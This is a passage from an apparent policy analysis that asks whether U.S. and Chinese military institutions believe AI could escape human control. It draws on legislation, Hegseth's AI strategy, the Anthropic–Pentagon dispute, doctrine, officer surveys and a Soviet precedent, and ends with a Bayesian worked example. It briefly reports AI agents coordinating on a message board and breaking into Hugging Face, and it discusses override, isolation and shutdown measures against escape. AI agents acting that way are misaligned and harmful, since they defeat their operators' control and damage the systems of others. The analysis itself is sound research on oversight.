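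The lawmakers most closely connected with the provision seem to have thought mainly about China. The U.S. Senate's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025), from July of that year, would have called the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. After the more cautious name became law, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March 2026 to stress the committee's importance for competition with China, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). The act as a whole also leans towards using AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold analysed its nearly two dozen AI provisions and found that many aim to speed up adoption, while others require the department to set standards for governing AI.

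None of this shows what the Pentagon believes. Congress wrote the section, and the department has to comply whatever its officials think about AGI. If the Deputy Secretary attends a meeting about AGI because a statute requires it, that isn't evidence of the Deputy Secretary's own views. The section is fair evidence that enough members of Congress thought AGI was possible to want a plan, but it doesn't show how likely they thought it was. Legislators also accept hundreds of provisions together in an annual defence act, so many may never have considered this one.

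No public source appears to show whether the Pentagon formed the committee on time or whether it has met, and the act does not require the Pentagon to announce either. The Deputy Secretary must report the committee's findings to the defence committees by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. That report will deserve more weight than the section that ordered it, because senior officials will have to say in the department's name what they expect from AGI. A paragraph on how a system might evade an override would be the first plain evidence of concern about AI escape in a Pentagon text at that level. If the report only recommends that commanders keep the ability to override AI, it will be as ambiguous as the act.

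Senators have since proposed more detailed rules for weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on June 10, 2026. The bill would require autonomous weapons to let people intervene or terminate an attack, and to have fail-safes that return them to manual control. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that it would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. These measures are suited to weapons that malfunction. The repository might still include the first signs of an AI resisting control, since investigators would record unintended behaviour before they knew its cause. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the final text was uncertain when Liang wrote.

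### "Imperfect alignment" in the January 2026 strategy

Hegseth signed a new AI strategy on January 9, 2026. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, set out to become an "AI-first" force, led by seven projects. One of them, Agent Network, would develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", that is, from the first plan to the strike itself. The department also wanted to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

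Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "the risks of imperfect alignment", a phrase that sounds as if it came from the literature on AI safety. In that literature, alignment means that a system pursues the objectives people intend, and a capable enough system with imperfect alignment might resist correction. If Hegseth meant the word in that sense, he acknowledged a danger close to AI escape and judged it smaller than the danger of losing a race.

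He may have used imperfect alignment to mean only that offices would move ahead before all their plans agreed. The strategy does not define "alignment", and elsewhere the same memorandum uses the word in its ordinary bureaucratic sense. The strategy is "aligned with" the administration's AI Action Plan, and existing guidance must be brought into line with the new orders. The surrounding sentences, on cycle times and rates of adoption, also fit this reading quite well. The technical sense is supported by the fact that he weighs alignment as a *risk* of deploying AI quickly, and an official writing about frontier models in 2026 would probably know how their makers use the word.

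The technical sense seems somewhat more likely, but it wouldn't establish belief in AI escape, because engineers also call a model misaligned when it flatters its users or refuses a harmless request. The open text mentions neither AGI nor a system that humans can't stop, though a classified annex may go further.

Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, and he set up a monthly board that could waive requirements not set by statute. Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education, reports that he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks". Someone who feared either AI escape or a drone hitting the wrong truck would be reluctant to loosen tests in this way. The strategy is therefore evidence of a greater tolerance for risk in general, and it doesn't show which of the two dangers Hegseth took less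 seriously.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic argued about

Hegseth also ordered that contracts for AI services include standard language permitting "any lawful use", which led to the department's dispute with Anthropic. The company, whose Claude models were already running on classified networks, would not drop its contract's exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Because Anthropic is known for warning about AI and one of the exceptions concerned weapons, the dispute is a reasonable place to look for concern about AI escape.

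AI escape does not appear in Anthropic's public case. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and that using it there would endanger soldiers and civilians. He also said that such weapons could not match the judgement of trained troops and needed guardrails that did not yet exist. He objected to surveillance because it conflicts with democratic values. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for national defence, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable. More research and better testing would meet his objection about reliability, so he was describing weapon failure. He repeated the argument in a later statement quoted by TechCentral.ie.

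The Pentagon replied that the law, not a supplier, should determine how it uses AI. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes" and that Anthropic was jeopardizing military operations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He also denied any interest in deploying autonomous weapons. Taken literally, this denial is hard to reconcile with a directive that permits such weapons and a planned command for robotic warfare, but he may have been speaking only of what the department wanted from Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control" the American military. The central issue for both men was the control that one group of people has over another.

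The courts then had to decide which risks the Pentagon could lawfully act on. On March 3 Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and the department ordered the removal of all Anthropic products within 180 days. It relied on two statutes, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains why the courts ruled differently on each. In August a federal court in California set aside the designation under the narrower statute, which covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the removal under the other statute, which covers manipulation by "any person". The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive.

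ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorized and necessary. Of the five fears, this is closest to enemy takeover, except that the party controlling the machine would be an American supplier. The department's remedy also assumed that it could remove Claude whenever it chose, although it could not make Claude carry out every task it wanted.

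The dispute is a reminder that people may not mention a danger even when they take it seriously. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, which suggests that he had larger dangers in mind than faulty drones. Yet he left those dangers out of a statement about weapons, perhaps because reliability was the argument most likely to persuade a military customer, or because he thought it was the one that applied to models at the time. Pentagon officials could likewise take AI escape seriously without mentioning it in a contract dispute.

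### Officials after the summer of 2026

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July gave American officials a reason to address AI escape directly. Formal texts on the incident may exist, possibly classified, but when two senior officials spoke publicly in September, they discussed the wider debate about slowing AI down.

On September 23, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI official, rejected a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", MeriTalk reports. He acknowledged only that there are "risks with any technology" one integrates. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that the United States must not lose the AI race, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a Hungarian report relaying a Politico article.

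Neither remark names a danger specific enough to classify. Stanley's comparison of slowing down to disarmament is some evidence that he did not think an advanced AI would probably turn on its owner, because a country that disarms gives up weapons it controls. But an official who considered escape unlikely, or who expected China to run the same risk anyway, could make the same comparison. Both men were also defending the President's policy in public, so their remarks are limited evidence of what they privately believed.

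Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut applied the incident to the military. Népszava quotes him as saying that a runaway AI that hacks websites and damages systems is as much a possibility for the Pentagon as for any other organization. He thought the department was capable of assessing such risks but had so far avoided the responsibility. His remark, like the steering committee provision, is evidence about Congress, but it comes closer to AI escape than anything Stanley or Meink said. He didn't say whether the Pentagon could stop such a system.

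The Pentagon's vocabulary changed in the autumn of 2026. On September 29 the White House presented an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes them as part of the administration's preference for working with the industry over regulating it. In November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the "Super Intelligence Office" but said that the mission and existing programmes would stay the same, according to *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026). From then on, even a routine software purchasing notice may carry the word "superintelligence", so an analyst who searches Pentagon documents for it will find a sharp increase at the end of 2026 that reflects the office's new name.

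## Checking the writings against purchases, delegation and officers' opinions

The Pentagon renamed its AI office without changing the office's programmes. A military can easily change its vocabulary, so an analyst should also look at what it buys, which decisions it delegates to machines, and what its officers tell researchers.

### What each fear would lead a military to do

A military that fears its weapons will fail can be expected to spend money on testing, on radio links that an enemy can't jam or imitate, and on controls that let an operator override a machine. A military that fears its AI will escape human control would want all of these too, but it would also restrict general-purpose agents, isolate them from other systems, and plan for a system that resists shutdown.

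| Practice | If the military fears only weapon failure | If it also fears AI escape |
|---|---|---|
| Field tests and secure links | Yes | Yes |
| Override controls | Yes | Yes, and out of the system's own reach |
| Isolated networks | Yes, to keep enemies out | Yes, and to keep the AI in |
| Limits on general-purpose agents | Where they make too many mistakes | Even where they perform well |
| Drills for a system that resists shutdown | No | Yes |

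The first practice can't show which of the two fears a military has, and isolation seldom can. Militaries kept their secret networks apart from the internet long before they worried about AI. Inspecting whatever an AI sends out of its network could reflect a fear of escape or a fear of leaks. Limits on agents that perform well would be better evidence, because the military would be giving up something useful. Drills against a resisting system would be hard to explain without a fear that AI might resist control.

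### What the PLA asked companies to build

Some of the best public evidence of what the PLA wants to buy comes from its requests for proposals, in which it invites companies to bid for work. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find the relevant documents, which the model also translated. They then read a large subset themselves, consulting the Chinese originals. This first paper covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

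The PLA wanted software that would predict social unrest and political tensions from news, social media and business data. It also wanted help finding submarines, tracking ships and working out which way a satellite was facing. It requested a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect material in at least ten languages and put new faces on people in videos.

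Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA was trying out prototypes and did not expect much from any one of them. This is a better explanation than indifference to risk. Building a cheap prototype is one way to discover how a system fails, and the study found no requests for major weapons systems, where haste would be most dangerous. Indifference is still a possible reading, because half a year leaves little time for testing and PLA authors complain that China lacks common test standards.

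According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA is especially interested in decision aids because it sees them as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. *PLA Daily* keeps affirming the final authority of the same officers whom the leadership criticized in the "Five Incapables." A leadership that doubts its officers may accept a fairly unreliable machine because it considers the officers unreliable too, but it may also be slow to let anyone below it make decisions. Writing for CEPA, a policy institute, Bresnick suggested that the PLA's centralized decision-making could keep it from making full use of decision aids. If the PLA delegates little to AI, that may therefore reflect a general reluctance to delegate.

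### Requirements for reliability and control

The PLA's requests do include reliability requirements. It asked for cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, and for up to 97 per cent accuracy in identifying people from the side of the face. It required "high reliability" communications for a network linking units in several domains. It also requested algorithms to counter enemy jamming and AI tools to detect backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system.

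One would expect a military that worries about malfunction and enemy takeover to make these purchases. But they are only modest evidence of that worry, because almost any buyer of a camera will specify an error rate.

Probasco and colleagues report no group of requests for ways to override, shut down or contain AI. The PLA did ask for software to score people by the dangerous websites they had registered on, and for a platform to hunt for intruders in its networks, but both are for watching humans or their malware. A request for software to watch the PLA's own AI agents in the same way would have been some evidence of concern that they might escape, but the researchers don't mention one.

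This silence is weak evidence, though. An off-switch is normally part of a product, so a military would not advertise for one separately. Override controls are most likely to appear in requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, most of which CSET has set aside for later papers. The dataset contains no classified documents, and the researchers did not count requests by type. The requests are no longer online, and CSET withholds references to individual documents because they are sensitive, so other analysts can't easily search them for 失控 (loss of control).

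In one request, the PLA sought a platform on which multiple agents would simulate social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people into revealing secrets or weakening security. This seems hard to reconcile with a fear of escape, because an escaped AI could use the same skill to stay free. But the officials wrote the request in 2023 or 2024, when even someone who expected AI to escape one day could reasonably have thought the available models too weak to do it.

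### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

American joint targeting doctrine sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack. The latest public edition is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reporters saw the text, and NDTV republished their article.

In a new chapter on the future of targeting, the drafters describe current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. They expect a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. They add that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", leaving humans out of the loop.

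The official who told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" also said that the Pentagon's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". These statements don't contradict the doctrine, because they are about the present and the drafters were describing a possible future. The word "critical" also leaves room for machines to make decisions that the Pentagon considers minor. The drafters' forecast does not authorize any weapon, and a completely autonomous one would normally still have to pass the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09.

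The drafters also warn commanders to "avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and say that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". An appendix on the history of automation in targeting includes a reminder that automation can't replace human thinking. The first and last warnings are about commanders who defer to the machine. None of the passages Bloomberg quotes is about a system that resists the people monitoring it.

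Human monitoring is a sensible safeguard only if the person watching can step in. The drafters evidently expect that to be possible for at least some systems that start actions on their own, so the doctrine is mild evidence that they don't believe AI will escape human control. It is weaker evidence of the current leadership's views than its date suggests. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a "multi-year process" that drew on exercises and wargames, so some of the thinking may predate the Trump administration.

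### Agents for commanders and a headquarters for drones

The armed forces have already handed AI much of the work that comes before a decision to strike. The Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, American commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. People still approve the strikes, but a staff of 20 can't redo the work of 2,000, so they have to accept much of the system's output without checking it.

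The Pentagon announced a further step in June 2026, when Cameron Stanley, its chief AI official, said it was building "an interoperable network of AI agents" to give commanders better information faster, with human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". If the Pentagon feared AI escape, we would expect it to do nearly the opposite, because agents that can exchange information across a network can also coordinate, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board before they broke into Hugging Face.

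But Stanley made the announcement before that incident, and he did not describe the network's safeguards. Its designers may restrict what the agents can send one another, or give them read-only access to databases. An order after July that tightened such limits would be better evidence of concern about escape than any speech, but the Pentagon would probably classify it.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is about drones and robots. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth proposed a single four-star headquarters to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. A memo of November 30, which Vincent obtained, gives the command's mission as working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The officials in charge were to discuss the command's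 buying powers with Congress by the end of December and propose a commander to the President by January 7, 2027. A new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

The approved mission mentions cost and speed but not testing or human control. This shows what the Pentagon wants quickly, and perhaps that it doesn't expect unreliable drones to defeat the purpose. It shows almost nothing about what the Pentagon believes about AI escape, which is unlikely to begin with cheap drones. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth had already ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems by early July. The "new oversight" in its headline is oversight of a procurement portfolio rather than of what the machines do.

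### How far American officers trust AI

Purchases and doctrine reflect the decisions of a few officials. The most direct evidence of other officers' opinions is an experiment that Lushenko conducted at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). The armed forces choose their future generals and admirals from the officers who study at these colleges. Most of the officers there at the time were between 36 and 55 years old.

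Lushenko asked the officers to imagine a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against an equally strong opponent. He randomly varied nine features of the scenario, including the system's precision, its autonomy, how many civilians died and which other countries had adopted it. Each officer rated their trust for nine versions on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

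Trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a human. It rose from 0.59 at the lowest precision to 0.70 at the highest. The officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more under American or international regulation than under none. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 when they were highest.

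These officers distrusted full autonomy less than their written comments might suggest. A score of 0.59 is on the trusting side of the midpoint, although one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." That comment meets half of the off-switch test for belief in AI escape, since better testing apparently wouldn't satisfy the officer, who nevertheless gave no sign of expecting a machine to resist correction. Another officer wanted strike systems with no accountable human to be more than 95 per cent accurate, which is a concern about weapon failure. A third warned against becoming "beholden" to autonomous systems, which sounds more like a concern about deference.

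Lushenko defines trust as a willingness to use a technology because one expects it to "reliably perform as expected", so low trust on this definition means doubt about a tool's performance. His scenarios also specify how well the technology worked, including its contribution to the mission. An officer who thought an AI might pursue its own course would have had to set that worry aside to answer. In *Trust but Verify*, a Modern War Institute article on the same survey, Lushenko worries that officers who don't trust AI will underuse it and, for example, take too long to approve targets.

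### When people follow a machine's bad advice

Other researchers have measured deference directly. In 2022 Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, who later presented the revised Directive 3000.09 for the Pentagon, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants answered, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little more experience relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The sample included 1,000 urban Chinese adults, but all participants were members of the public, so the results don't show what American or Chinese officers think.

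Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. Both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials.

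The cadets also changed their answers more often when they read that their adviser had been extensively tested and trained (8.5 per cent of cases) than when testing was still going on (4.6 per cent). It made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. People who respond this way treat AI as fallible equipment that testing can make more dependable, which is the same attitude that underlies a fear of weapon failure. However, the cadets had little reason to consider other dangers, since software that identifies aircraft is unlikely to escape human control.

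### No questions about AI escape

None of these researchers reports asking whether an AI might keep people from correcting it. The West Point survey has the closest questions. Cadets worried about the dangers of AI more often than the civilians did (36.2 per cent against 16.2), but they were much less willing to call AI "sinister". More cadets rejected that description than accepted it, by 32.8 percentage points, while more civilians accepted it than rejected it, by 6.9 points. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets worry about the consequences of using AI and don't attribute malice to it.

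That may be right, but it doesn't settle whether the cadets believe in AI escape. An AI could escape without malice, so a cadet could reject "sinister" and still expect escape. And "dangers" could refer to any of the five fears. Comparing the cadets with the civilians is also less reliable for opinions than for the aircraft task, because the civilians answered in 2022, before ChatGPT became famous, and the cadets answered in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap doesn't matter much because the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. But people can become more worried about AI without understanding it any better.

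A useful survey question would be how likely an AI agent is to interfere when its operators are about to switch it off. Researchers would need to ask separately about today's systems and those officers expect in ten years, since an officer could trust the first and fear the second. Even good answers would show only what individual officers believe, not what the Pentagon has concluded. No comparable survey of PLA officers appears to be public, and the PLA would be unlikely to allow one.

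### Why a military may deploy what it fears

The Pentagon's actions suggest that it doesn't believe AI could escape. It is building networks of AI agents and planning for completely autonomous weapons, and a military that believed AI could escape would do neither.

The first premise is too strong, because an arms race can lead a military to deploy a system it fears. Suppose a general thinks that a network of agents has a 2 per cent chance of escaping human control, and that doing without it would raise the chance of losing a war by 10 percentage points. He will deploy the network unless he thinks escape is more than five times as bad as defeat. The case for deployment is stronger if he expects the enemy to build a similar network anyway. The enemy's network could also escape and harm both countries, so his own restraint would remove only part of the danger.

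The targeting doctrine contains some evidence of this kind of reasoning. It cites "our adversaries' own advances in AI" as a reason that full autonomy may become necessary, and people also use the language of necessity for things they would rather avoid. But the drafters were thinking about the speed of combat, and the same reasoning would apply if the worst they feared was a drone hitting the wrong truck.

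Lushenko's results fit the objection too. He expected officers to trust AI more if adversaries were also using it, but their trust was about the same whichever country had adopted the technology. Competition may therefore push a military to field systems without making its officers any more confident in them. Lushenko also points out that superiors can order officers to adopt AI, so an armed force can deploy a system that many of its members distrust.

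Racing explains why a military that fears its AI agents could escape would still deploy them, but not why it would neglect precautions that take little time. It could install a power switch that the software can't reach, keep a record of the agents' messages where the agents can't alter it, and rehearse a shutdown once a year. Neglecting these measures would be better evidence of disbelief in escape than deploying the agents. Outsiders can't establish that the measures are absent, because a military has good reason to hide how its command network can be switched off.

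Analysts can also look at military work that involves no pressure to keep up with a rival. The PLA, for example, requested a system based on a large language model to watch for early signs of an epidemic. No battle depends on such a system reacting within seconds, so a military that feared AI escaping human control could have used simpler software with little loss. The request is mild evidence that the officials behind it did not have this fear, though it would be stronger evidence if the models of 2023 and 2024 had been more capable. A similar request today, for a capable agent with unrestricted internet access, would be harder to reconcile with a belief that AI could escape.

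## Weighing the evidence: the Soviet precedent and a worked estimate

Analysts who infer a military's beliefs from its writings seldom learn whether they were right. A partial exception is the American specialists who read Soviet military texts in the 1970s and 1980s to judge whether Moscow believed it could win a nuclear war. As the Soviet Union fell apart, some of the people who had planned for that war agreed to answer questions.

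### Did Moscow think it could win a nuclear war?

The Soviet Union modernized its nuclear forces during the 1970s, which made the United States feel increasingly vulnerable, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008). In July 1977 the Harvard historian Richard Pipes published "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" in *Commentary*. A few months later he told a dinner audience that most members of the Carter administration wrongly accepted the theory of mutual destruction (The Harvard Crimson, 1977). Pipes thought that Soviet leaders rejected this theory and expected the better-prepared country to win and survive.

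Pipes had already put a similar view to the government. In 1976 the Director of Central Intelligence gave a group of outside experts, known as Team B, access to secret material and asked them for a rival estimate of Soviet aims. Pipes led the group, which concluded that Soviet leaders believed "nuclear war could be fought and won".

Soviet officials said the opposite in public. Leonid Brezhnev called nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness", according to Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*. Those who sided with Pipes thought such statements were meant for foreigners. The Hoover Institution, in recommending his article, argues that from the late 1960s Moscow went to great lengths to convince Americans that it shared their ideas about nuclear war, while Soviet officers wrote what they really thought in professional publications that few American researchers could read.

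Raymond Garthoff, who had taken part in arms control negotiations with Moscow, disagreed with Pipes. He argued that Soviet leaders accepted mutual deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could retaliate, and considered the resulting balance basically stable. He also thought the political leadership had given up seeking military superiority. Fritz Ermarth took a middle position in *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* (1978). He suggested that Moscow wanted to be able to survive and defeat its main enemy if deterrence failed, and hoped that building this ability would help prevent a war.

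### What Soviet planners said afterwards

From 1990 John Hines, a former US Army officer who had analysed Soviet strategy for the government, interviewed about 20 Soviet generals, weapons designers and Party officials. He asked everyone the same questions as far as he could, tried to see people separately, and avoided telling them what others had said. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) reported the results to the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Hines's doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), draws on the same interviews.

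The planners described a leadership that did not expect to win a nuclear war. In June 1968 the director of the leading missile research institute told a meeting attended by Defence Minister Andrei Grechko that the Soviet Union could not win one, even if it struck first. General Andrian Danilevich described a 1972 exercise in which a simulated American attack killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 per cent of the country's industry. When Brezhnev had to press a button to order the practice retaliation, he turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked Grechko several times whether this was definitely an exercise.

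Soviet authors nevertheless kept writing that victory was possible. Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modelled nuclear war for the General Staff, explained that the state had to maintain this belief officially for ideological reasons. The authorities also kept the findings of the 1972 study from circulating, and later models assumed that some warheads would fail or miss, which made the predicted losses more acceptable. So an officer who wrote about victory may have been sincere, because he had never seen the calculations that frightened his superiors.

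Some of the testimony fits Pipes's reading better. Danilevich admitted that, until the early 1980s, planners accepted that a nuclear war might be survivable. Tsygichko took the government's investment in shelters and food stocks as a sign that the political leadership was willing to enter such a war in some circumstances. But the leadership could have prepared to survive a nuclear war without expecting to gain anything from it.

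The interviews are not conclusive. Memories fade, and retired generals of a defeated state have reason to present themselves as sensible men who never wanted a war. Hines also had a stake in the answer, because in the early 1980s he had argued against the analysts he calls the "war-fighter" school. He complains that intelligence managers removed the content from his briefing to the Joint Chiefs. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) accept the main finding on victory and say that it does not support Pipes. They also report that Andrew Marshall, whose office sponsored the study, was not persuaded by everything in it.

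Documents confirm a related part of the testimony, in which nearly all the interviewees said they had thought the United States was preparing a first strike. History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* quotes a secret speech in which Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, made it the agency's "main objective" from 1981 not to miss preparations for such an attack. This is good evidence that the Soviet government feared an attack, but it could still have hoped to win the war that followed.

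### Which inferences held and which failed

Both Pipes and Garthoff were partly right. Analysts on Pipes's side correctly inferred that the Soviet Union wanted nuclear superiority and had plans to fight if deterrence failed. Garthoff was wrong about superiority, and he overstated how far Soviet leaders accepted their own vulnerability, but he was right that they relied on deterrence. Pipes's central claim, that they expected to win a nuclear war, seems to have been false.

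Hines traces Garthoff's main error, which concerned vulnerability, to his sources. The interviews supported the findings that Garthoff had based on the General Staff's restricted journal and on lectures from its academy. On vulnerability, he had relied mostly on open publications and conversations with Soviet diplomats.

The rule that writing meant for colleagues is more honest than writing meant for foreigners has an important exception. In 1966 the same Soviet general edited two textbooks on tactics with the same title. The secret one dealt entirely with conventional fighting under the threat of nuclear attack, while the open one dealt mostly with nuclear war. Soviet officers did not openly publish the secret book's preference for conventional fighting until 1982. Hines thinks the military deliberately kept up a public image of readiness to use nuclear weapons because it helped deter the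 West. A foreigner who studied only the open book would have been reading a text for officers that was also part of a message to the enemy. Brezhnev's public statements on whether anyone could win a nuclear war were also closer to the planners' private views than the official doctrine was.

Inferences from Soviet weapons failed for a different reason. American analysts saw factories turning out far more missiles than deterrence seemed to require and concluded that the generals were preparing to fight and win. According to the interviews, the arms industry often built what suited it, an explanation Marshall doubted. At one time the Soviet rocket forces had ten different missiles for the same mission, and Dmitrii Ustinov, who oversaw the arms industry and later became defence minister, refused to reduce the number because he worried about unemployment.

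Analysts also misread Soviet precautions. The officials who pushed for stronger missile silos and mobile launchers in 1969 wanted missiles that could survive an American attack and retaliate, but analysts took the silos and launchers as signs of a plan to fight a long nuclear war.

Soviet analysts made a similar mistake about the United States. Satellite photographs showed that American silos were close together and poorly protected by Soviet standards. Soviet tests had shown that a nuclear explosion on the ground could disable a silo a kilometre away, and the General Staff assumed that American scientists knew this too. It concluded that the Americans did not expect their missiles to have to survive an attack, and so must intend to fire them first. But the Americans judged such attacks by a different standard. They counted a missile as destroyed only if satellites could see permanent damage,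 so they planned to use air bursts, and most of them did not appreciate how worried Soviet planners were about ground explosions.

Some errors came from careless reading. In the early 1980s analysts cited Soviet statements from the 1950s and 1960s without checking that they still applied. Some translated *voina*, the ordinary Russian word for war, as "war-fighting". Many assumed that the Soviet leadership had a single view, although Grechko favoured striking first and Ustinov and the scientist Mstislav Keldysh favoured being able to strike second. An analyst could find authentic statements for either position and treat statements for the other as propaganda.

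### How to calculate what a text is worth

Soviet claims that nuclear war could be won misled analysts. If the leadership believed in victory, officers were almost certain to write about it, and if it didn't, ideology still required them to. Texts that officers would write either way can't show what a leadership believes, however many there are and however alarming they sound.

The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number. For AI, it is the probability that a text would appear if the defence establishment believes in AI escape, divided by the probability that it would appear if the establishment only distrusts its weapons. A ratio of 1 means the text doesn't help tell the two apart. A ratio of 2 means the text is twice as likely to appear if the establishment believes in escape, and a ratio of one half means it is half as likely.

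To use the ratio, an analyst needs a starting estimate in the form of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds turns them back into a probability.

The calculation assumes that a defence establishment either believes in AI escape or merely distrusts the weapons. This is a simplification, because an establishment may have no view or be divided, as the Soviet leadership was. In the example below, the PLA "believes in AI escape" if enough of its senior leaders expect escape for the PLA to plan for it.

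### A worked estimate for the PLA

All the figures in this example are invented to show how the parts of the evidence combine.

Suppose an analyst thinks, before reading anything, that there is a 20 per cent chance the PLA believes AI could escape human control. The analyst then considers four pieces of evidence.

- *PLA Daily* and the military journals print general warnings about runaway weapons. Nearly any army that buys drones would print them, so the analyst gives them a probability of 0.95 if the PLA believes in escape and 0.90 if it only distrusts its weapons.
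- *PLA Daily* printed one article, by Rong and Hu, asking whether people can truly control AGI. The analyst thinks such an article twice as likely if the PLA believes in escape, at 0.6 against 0.3. The second figure is fairly high because professors sometimes raise questions that their superiors don't worry about.
- The defence ministry used *The Terminator* to criticize the United States. Beijing had a use for this statement whatever it believed, so the figures are close, at 0.5 against 0.4.
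- Outsiders have found no precautions in the PLA's practice that match a fear of escape. The analyst gives this a probability of 0.3 if the PLA believes in escape and 0.7 if it doesn't.

| Evidence | Probability if the PLA believes in AI escape | Probability if it only distrusts its weapons | Likelihood ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | | | 20% |
| General warnings about runaway weapons | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% |
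| One article on controlling AGI | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 35% |
| A statement aimed at a rival | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 40% |
| No matching precautions | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.43 | 22% |

The result is about 22 per cent, close to the analyst's starting estimate. The general warnings barely change the estimate. The AGI article raises it substantially, but the lack of precautions more than offsets that increase.

The same sum may be easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary defence establishments, of which 200 believe in AI escape. Of those 200, about 17 would produce all four pieces of evidence (200 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3). Of the 800 that only distrust their weapons, about 60 would (800 × 0.90 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.7). If an establishment produces all four, the chance that it believes in escape is therefore about 17 in 77, or 22 per cent.

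### Counting the same warning a hundred times

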